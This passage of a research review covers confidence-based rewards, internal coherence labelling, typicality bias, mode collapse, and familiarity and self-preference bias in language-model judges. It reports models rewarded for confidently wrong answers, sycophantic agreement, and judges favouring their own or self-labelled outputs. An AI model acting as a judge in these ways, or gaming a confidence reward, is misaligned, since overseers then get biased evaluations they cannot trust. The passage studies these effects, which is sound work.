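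On one problem from the study, training first helped the model and then hurt it. The problem asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, which is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this remainder but kept going back over whether it should be in another form, and ran out of space before giving an answer. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it solved the problem directly. After 80 steps, it set up the calculation correctly but added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13, and gave its answer without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became rarer during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this decline at first removed excessive doubt, but eventually stopped the model from reconsidering its mistakes.

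### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple model to show how confidence training can help and then harm. Before training, the model's answer has an 80% chance of starting with a hesitant wrong opening, a 19% chance of starting with the right opening and a 1% chance of starting with an assured wrong opening. The self-certainty of the text that follows is lowest after the hesitant opening, higher after the right one and highest after the assured wrong one. After an amount of training θ, the probabilities of the three openings are proportional to 0.80, 0.19 × e^θ and 0.01 × e^(2θ), respectively.

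| θ | Hesitant and wrong | Right | Assured and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | under 1% | 4% | 95% |

Accuracy improves at first because the model is more confident in the right answer than in its most common mistake. Accuracy then falls because the model is even more confident in a rarer mistake. The model's average self-certainty keeps rising as accuracy falls.

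Lu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained real models with Intuitor. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving when Zhang and colleagues stopped training it, but it also declined in these longer runs.

Near the peak of its accuracy, a model trained with Intuitor correctly listed all the divisors of 284. By the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list, then checked the incomplete list several times without correcting it. Its self-certainty was higher for this answer than for the earlier, correct one.

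Lu and colleagues propose a remedy, selective internal feedback, that uses the same signal more sparingly. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions. The method sorts each solution's tokens by self-certainty and averages their scores in ten windows, from most to least certain. A solution beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows. It earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, so a few extremely confident passages are not enough. Training ignores solutions shorter than 550 tokens and skips a problem if all the remaining solutions would earn the same reward.

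This made training far more stable. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy across 12 mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 39.2% before training to 45.3% at the end. Intuitor reached only 43.5%, even though Lu and colleagues used its best version from partway through training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average rose from 24.0% to 39.2%, while Intuitor reached 34.5%. A small Llama assistant gained only 1.5 percentage points, and the majority-vote reward did better on that model.

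Simpler ways of limiting the signal did not work. When only the two solutions with the highest ordinary self-certainty were rewarded, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the validation problems rose to 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. When 40% of the solutions were discarded at random, the model finished at 15.1%. So the improvement depends on how the method selects solutions, not just on training with fewer of them.

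The selection is still only a weak guide to correctness, since the solutions the method kept were just 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full set. Accuracy on the training problems also fell from 75.2% to 71.1% between the middle and the end of the run, a much smaller decline than Intuitor's. A wrong solution would still earn the reward if the model were more certain throughout it than throughout the others.

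*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds verified solutions for a small number of training questions. On those questions, if the model's reasoning steps do little to raise the probability of its final answer, the method gives the confidence reward less weight and relies more on the verified solution. With limited supervision, Qwen2.5-3B trained this way averaged 54.1% on three cybersecurity tests and one general test, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor. Experts who read the reasoning found that a small rise in confidence was a fairly good sign of poorly supported conclusions, but a large rise was not a reliable sign of good reasoning.

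### Labels that predict one another

A vote looks for agreement among answers to a single question. Internal coherence maximisation looks for agreement across a whole collection of questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it to train models on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. It begins with a base model and a set of claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for the set of true and false labels with the highest score:

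score = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea that the model has learned. The constant α sets how much the sum counts relative to the penalty for contradictions. Two different answers to the same problem contradict each other if both are labelled "true". The same applies to "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without the penalty, labelling every claim "true" could score very well, because each label would be easy to predict.

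There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It picks a few claims, typically eight, labels them at random and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, preferably one that could contradict a claim it has already labelled. It can also return to an earlier claim and change its label.
3. It shows the model the other labelled claims and chooses the label that the model finds more probable.
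4. If the new label creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. It sometimes accepts a lower score, which helps the search escape from a poor set of labels, but does so less often for large losses and as the search goes on.

The search needs two to four of these attempts per claim on average. Wen and colleagues then train the base model on the finished labels. Like a validator score, the method still relies on likelihood, but only the likelihood of the words "True" and "False".

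The table compares the result with training on reference labels. These labels are the correct answers, except in the row for preferred replies, where they come from people. The models are Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest.

| Task | Coherence labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9 | 92.0 |
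| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 |

When Wen and colleagues simply prompted the base models for an answer, accuracy was 48% in mathematics, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on preferred replies. The TruthfulQA result is striking because Lin and colleagues designed that test so that likely answers would be false. A model that tends to repeat a myth can evidently still hold enough information to identify it as a myth. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for consistent judgements in a model's activations, reached only 63%.

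Some of these models may have seen the test questions during pretraining, and Wen and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no access to Llama's training text. They argue that the models' low scores before training make this less likely. The method also beat human labels on preferred replies, but those labels came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority opinion of four people. The method was therefore better than individual judgements at predicting what a group would prefer.

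Wen and colleagues used the blog posts to test whether the method could exceed human performance. Each pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman. They chose this task because base models already outperform people at it, so training on human labels would limit the model's accuracy. Five annotators identified the man's post correctly about 60% of the time, while the method reached about 80%, as good as training on the correct labels.

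They also built a task that the method was bound to fail. They supposed that someone prefers poems about the sun, and created pairs in which only one poem used the word "sun". The instructions asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's standard for a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can only find standards that the model already has, so it can't discover an individual's taste. This is a serious limit if endorsement means preference.

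For general helpfulness, the model's existing standard may be good enough. Wen and colleagues used a version of the method to have the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. They then trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. A separate, more advanced reward model rated this assistant about as good on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better in chat and safety and worse in mathematics and code. People still had to write the instruction to prefer helpful, harmless and honest replies, and Wen and colleagues say people would also need to check how a model interprets such instructions.

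In one control experiment, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the coherent labels. Models learned less from the labels with random errors. The researchers suspect that the coherent labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in the coherent labels probably follow a pattern, which would make them easier for a model to learn than random errors.

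### When something else stands out more than the truth

A set of labels can be perfectly coherent without being about truth. For example, if someone labelled political statements by whether they were left-wing, a model could predict each label from the others very well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the data contain a property that is more salient to the model than truth.

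In place of internal coherence maximisation, they used a related method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. In this method, the model labels some examples, and its labels then serve as examples for the next round. They also tested several kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search.

In one test, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a character to the prompt who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The model had no reason to treat any of these features as evidence, but agreement seems to have stood out much more than the others. This is a form of sycophancy, although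 the model agrees with the character rather than the user.

Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, which were unrelated in the data. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, almost every method still produced a coherent classification that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

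In a further test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, some typical of liberals and some of conservatives. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and value judgements something in between. The researchers measured how much of the spread in the scores came from mathematics, weighting the two types of claim equally. A figure of 50% would mean the method was equally confident about both. The figure was below 60% for every unsupervised method and for probes trained on easy factual questions, even though some of these methods judged the mathematics well. The mixture is artificial, and some methods only learned to tell the two sources of text apart. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident score as evidence that a question has a factual answer.

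Real data may also contain very few examples of what a method is supposed to find. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones, a task where guessing gets 50% of pairs right. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples ranked more than 75% of pairs correctly.

The researchers could detect these failures only because they had the correct labels. The methods are most useful when nobody has those labels, so an unsupervised system could be following political leaning or a character's opinion without anyone noticing.

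Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies that helped in some cases, but neither was reliable across the tests. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would detect the right property. On the PolitiFact statements, the only methods that followed accuracy more than politics were combinations of probes built from the main directions in which the model's activations varied. The other remedy was to add some easy examples with known labels, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger. A probe trained only on the easy examples was unaffected by the shortage of malicious commands, and it ranked 87% of the pairs correctly with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with the 8B version.

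## Do human raters approve of text because it is familiar?

Developers collect human ratings to get a judgement of quality that, unlike likelihood, doesn't depend on how common the words are. But people tend to like what is familiar and to believe claims they have encountered before. Since a base model learns from what people write, the likelihood it assigns to a text is a reasonable measure of how familiar the text will seem. If raters favour familiar text, a model trained on their ratings will learn to favour it too, even if the reward doesn't explicitly include likelihood. Endorsement here mostly means preference, although the best-studied of these psychological effects concerns judgements of truth.

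### How familiarity changes people's judgements

People often come to like something more just because they have seen or heard it several times. The psychologist Robert Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect in 1968, and researchers have since found it for drawings, music and nonsense words. But liking tends to rise over the first exposures and then fall, and *The Psychologist* describes a study that found no effect for faces.

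A common explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy information feels to take in. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to this feeling than to its source. The ease may come from the claim itself, since a coherent argument is easier to follow. It may also come from something irrelevant, such as having read the claim before or seeing it in a colour that stands out from the background.

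The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge repeated statements as truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, tested it with 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, which few college students would have known to be true or false. One of the false statements, quoted in *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session, whether true or false, and stayed the same for the rest.

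Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a similar experiment with 567 people and four delays, from none to a month. They found the effect at every delay. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, which suggests publication bias. After correction for this, the estimated effect was small, at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than about 64% of new ones. The size of the effect varied a lot between studies. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, the effect persisted when people knew the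 relevant facts or earned money for accuracy, but it was unreliable for extremely implausible statements.

Because the experimenters choose which statements to repeat, they can be fairly sure that familiarity causes the difference. But comparing two chatbot replies is a different task, and *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most of this research uses trivia statements.

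### Typicality bias in preference data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate AI replies have a similar tendency, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward behind a rater's choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when raters compare two replies. Here r_true is the actual quality of reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reply's likelihood under the base model. If α is zero, raters judge on quality alone. If α is above zero, they prefer the more likely of two equally good replies.

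To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how well the difference in log-likelihood per token predicted which reply had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Suppose Llama's perplexity is 10 on one reply and 5 on another. The log-likelihoods per token differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the second reply's reward is 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 0.39 higher, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 60% of the time.

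When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates only fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. They also checked four other preference datasets, most of which don't rate correctness separately. Across five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the preferred reply was also the more likely one 51.6% to 61.7% of the time. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest result is hardly distinguishable from chance. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, so those labels may reflect the familiarity bias of a model judge. This check also didn't control for quality, and the better reply may often have been the more likely one.

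Even in the HelpSteer test, one of two equally correct replies may be better organised or more complete, and easier to predict for that reason. A longer reply may also be both more helpful and more likely per token, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict. So α may partly measure approval that the replies deserved.

### How training can magnify the bias

Training on such ratings can turn a mild preference into a near-certain choice. Under the formula behind DPO, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. If the base model is the reference, the typicality term contributes a factor of

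exp(α log π_ref(y | x) / β) = π_ref(y | x)^(α/β)

and multiplying this by the reference model's own probability gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, so the exponent is 6. The base model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two equally good replies. Their sixth powers are 0.0467 and 0.0041, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 92% and 8%. For the tuned model to produce both equally often, the second reply would have to be good enough for unbiased raters to choose it over the first 56% of the time.

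When many replies are about equally good, as with jokes, the model can give nearly all its probability to the one that was already most likely under the base model. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. In an illustration from Zhang and colleagues, five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In another, a model asked to name a US state produces "California" 95% of the time.

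The evidence is stronger for the direction of this effect than for its size. The derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole reply, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for replies of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). For two replies of 100 tokens, it would be 1.05 instead of 6, and a 60–40 split between them would become about 60.5–39.5. The bias could still matter between replies that differ more. It would multiply the odds by 32 in favour of a reply with half the perplexity of the other. But the HelpSteer estimate doesn't support an exponent of 6 for answers longer than one token.

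### Asking for a range of replies

Verbalized sampling, the remedy that gives the paper its title, needs no further training. The user asks for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and can then pick one according to those probabilities. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it gives one particular joke when asked for a single joke. The most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

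The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match the ones it uses to choose tokens. But for US states, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. To measure how much diversity the method restores, Zhang and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model with published versions from each training stage. After preference training, direct requests for poems retained 24% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling retained about 67%.

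Much of the benefit may come from asking for several replies at once, with or without probabilities. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling had a larger advantage over the list for poems, at 2.39 against 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers. In up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked only for all the answers, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

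Stated probabilities seem more useful for predicting how people's answers vary. *CogGym* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro predict people's answers in experiments on human cognition, either by stating the distribution it expected or by answering each question ten times. For text experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 with stated distributions and 0.29 with repeated answers. Very small models may be unable to state a distribution at all. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave every outcome a probability of zero in 46 of 100 cases.

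Verbalized sampling should work whatever caused the collapse, as long as the model can still produce the other replies, so its success is not evidence that typicality bias was the cause.

### Other explanations for the lost variety

Optimisation can cause the same collapse even when raters have no bias. Suppose raters in the earlier example choose the 60% reply 55% of the time because it is slightly better. With β at 0.1 and α at zero, training again raises its probability to 92%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty for leaving the reference model only pushes against it.

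Much of the loss can also happen before preference training begins. The diversity score for Tülu's poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on sample answers, and then to 10.8% during DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that when a model loses diversity depends on its training data. They compared three lines of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

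| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think probably lost more at the first stage because it learned from sample answers by only two AI models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model.

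Some of the variety was worth losing because it came from mistakes. Wrong answers differ from each other and from the right one, so a model that makes fewer mistakes gives less varied answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divided how often two answers from a model match by how often two answers from people match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small assistant models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Training on more than about 3,000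 human answers brought all four within 10% of 1. The fourth model, which started closest to 1, became much less varied before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers and two started out less varied, and training moved all four towards the human level.

These results fit together if supervised fine-tuning copies the variety of its source, whether that is two AI models or thousands of survey respondents. It can also copy clichés. AI-written fiction is full of characters called Elara and Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites earlier work that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In the paper's own experiment with 20 models, combining verbalized sampling with a running count of the names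 already used cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

None of this rules out typicality bias, which would act mainly during preference training. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it, because a model would learn the same bias more accurately from a larger sample of biased choices. But Zhang and colleagues argue that the bias is a fundamental cause of mode collapse, and their evidence comes from existing ratings and models. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on ratings with and without the bias.

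### When familiarity is a good reason

Raters are sometimes right to prefer familiar text. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that fluency and truth often go together, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Clear writing is easy to read partly because it does what readers expect. A recipe that lists its ingredients first is both more predictable and better than one that introduces the flour halfway through. A preference for it belongs in r_true, and training it away would make the model's recipes worse.

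Very unlikely text is often nonsense, so raters are right to mark it down. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 people to rate 100 sentences from GPT-2 with a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, because the most likely sentences were often repetitive. A constant α can't describe this pattern, since it would give the most likely sentences the largest bonus. It could hold only over a middle range of likelihoods, where most replies from a modern assistant probably lie.

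Researchers could separate deserved approval from mere familiarity by borrowing the design of the illusory truth experiments. They could show raters some randomly chosen phrases, then test a week later whether the raters prefer replies that contain them. All raters would judge the same replies, so any difference would have to come from familiarity.

Even a reasonable preference can lead to mode collapse, because a rater compares two replies to one prompt and doesn't see how often the model repeats itself. Every rater might choose the joke about the mugged coffee because it may well be the better of two jokes for someone who hasn't heard it. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a model judge chose stories from the Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the Think and Instruct stories were about 63% less varied.

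## Do model judges favour text they find easy to predict?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model rate the output of another. These model judges rank models on leaderboards, pick the better reply for preference data and supply rewards during training. If a judge scores text higher because it finds the text easy to predict, its ratings partly reflect likelihood. Researchers call this familiarity bias. Several studies have found it, but it explains only part of judges' preference for their own writing, which first drew attention to it. In this section, endorsement mostly means judging one text better than another, although the experiments on repetition concern judgments of truth.

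### How researchers measure a judge's preference

A typical prompt shows the judge a user's request and two replies, A and B, and asks which is better. The judge can write out a verdict, but researchers often use the probabilities it gives to the tokens "A" and "B". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score for reply A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Like the validator score, this is the likelihood of a fixed short answer, so familiar wording in a reply raises it only if the wording influences the judge's choice.

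Many judges also favour replies in a particular position, such as first, so researchers show each pair in both orders and average the scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with judges from four open model families and found that the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. Indecision alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred reply with probability p each time gives two different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, about the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first reply 88% of the time. Averaging cancels this position bias, but it also hides any other preference in the pairs where the verdict flips.

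### The claim that self-preference is familiarity

The idea that judges favour their own writing because it has low perplexity comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025). They had eight models judge pairs of replies from 33,000 conversations in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between replies from two models. They measured bias as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its own reply, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one.

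GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.52. Its verdicts matched 94.5% of the human votes for its own replies but only 42.5% of the votes against them. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's reply began with a note that the model couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply was just a list. The human voter chose the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own reply.

A judge with no bias could also get a high score on this measure. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of the pairs behind these figures. If GPT-4's reply was better in 95 pairs out of 100, and people voted for the better reply 90% of the time, 14 votes would go against GPT-4 and 9.5 of them would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better reply would then agree with only 32% of the votes against GPT-4 and 99% of the votes for it, a difference of 0.67.

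To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given reply in each group. The comparison with people matters because predictable replies may also be better. Four of the six models they could test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in a further test. For most of the six, the effect of perplexity was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own reply. Since models usually find their own writing easy to predict, the researchers concluded that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

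The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The test left out GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, because its perplexities couldn't be obtained. One of the four models that responded strongly to perplexity, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own replies, which a preference for low perplexity can't explain.

Two other studies found familiarity bias in judges that score one text at a time. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The table shows the average perplexity, calculated with GPT-3, of the summaries that received each coherence rating.

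| Coherence rating | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the difference was much smaller. GPT-4 even tended to give higher ratings to summaries of more predictable news articles, although it was rating only the summaries. Articles whose summaries it rated 2 had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for articles whose summaries it rated 5. For the experts, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63.

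In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues subtracted human scores from a judge's scores and correlated the difference with the text's log-likelihood. A correlation of zero would mean no bias. When the judges rated sentences that express a set of structured facts, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For grammar corrections, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.21. GPT-3.5's own likelihoods weren't available, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's as an approximation.

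The bias also depended on which quality GPT-3.5 was rating. For the sentences about facts, the correlation was 0.26 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance. This makes sense, because fluent text tends to be predictable, so likelihood is some evidence of fluency, whereas relevance depends on the facts the sentence is supposed to express.

### A control for difficult questions

A judge might choose its own wrong answer over a right one without favouring itself. If it got the question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, so it may also misjudge others' answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a control for this. In pairs where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, it replaces only the judge's answer, using an equally unsuccessful one from another model. Only the extra probability that the judge gives its own answer,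 beyond what it gives the replacement, counts as self-preference.

They applied the control to 37,448 pairs while reproducing four earlier studies, not including the one by Wataoka and colleagues. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The table shows some of the variation, in percentage points.

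| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own inferior answer | Excess over the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | −17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice questions | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |

The second row is typical of the results that disappeared. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers 35.2%. Some self-preference remained on multiple-choice questions, instructions, translation and truthfulness, often in the larger models. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict did not reliably remove it.

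The control has weaknesses on open-ended tasks, where other models had to decide which answer was worse. Two answers can also be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and the models supplying replacements had similar success rates overall. Matching the answers more strictly gave similar results.

The 89.6% figure shows that there is far less self-preference to explain by familiarity, but it doesn't measure how much familiarity affects judgements overall. If a judge favours predictable text whoever wrote it, the replacement may get much the same advantage as the judge's own answer, and comparing the two cancels out that advantage.

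Some model judges are biased against their own replies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of replies that two other models had scored as about equally good. It compared how often a judge chose its own reply in both orders of presentation with a baseline of how often it chose a given reply when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own replies 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own replies and nine significantly disfavoured them. The study didn't measure perplexity, but models usually find their own writing easy to predict, so if a preference for low perplexity were the main influence, few models would disfavour their own replies.

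### What perplexity leaves unexplained

If judges favoured their own outputs because they found them predictable, the bias should disappear among outputs that are about equally predictable to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by dividing outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no bias. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable figure. Whether a judge could identify an output as its own was a better predictor of the bias, and the ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges recognised as their own.

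In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for language. They asked seven judges to choose between two answers to a multiple-choice question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer, whether or not it was correct. An obvious explanation is that models have seen more English, so they find it easier to predict.

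Zhou and colleagues examined this with M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages. When it chose between English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated only weakly with the difference in log-perplexity, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures shows that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. Perplexity per token is an imperfect measure here, because the same message may take more tokens in one language than in another. But given the weak correlation, familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

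Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. They then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. This effect disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time on every criterion. The result is consistent with judges recognising or favouring their own wording, but doesn't show which.

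The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 when the selection was labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A judge can therefore favour work it is told is its own, even when the wording is no more familiar.

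### Two model families followed through training

All of these studies tested finished models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. This training tends to make a model's writing less varied. If it also increased the model's preference for predictable writing, a judge would reward the loss of variety that its own training had produced.

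Each version of each model wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable the stories were using the base model of the other family. Log-perplexity, the average surprise per token, was 7% to 9% lower for stories from OLMo-2's later stages than for those from its base model, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr's. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the perplexity of Zephyr's stories from about 8.2 to 4.9. When measured with each family's final model, the stories also became more predictable at each stage, from the base model through fine-tuning to DPO, for all ten prompts.

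Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers fitted the equation

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability that the judge picks the first story, and surprise is log-perplexity. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant. The table gives b for the question of which story is better.

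| Stage of the judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
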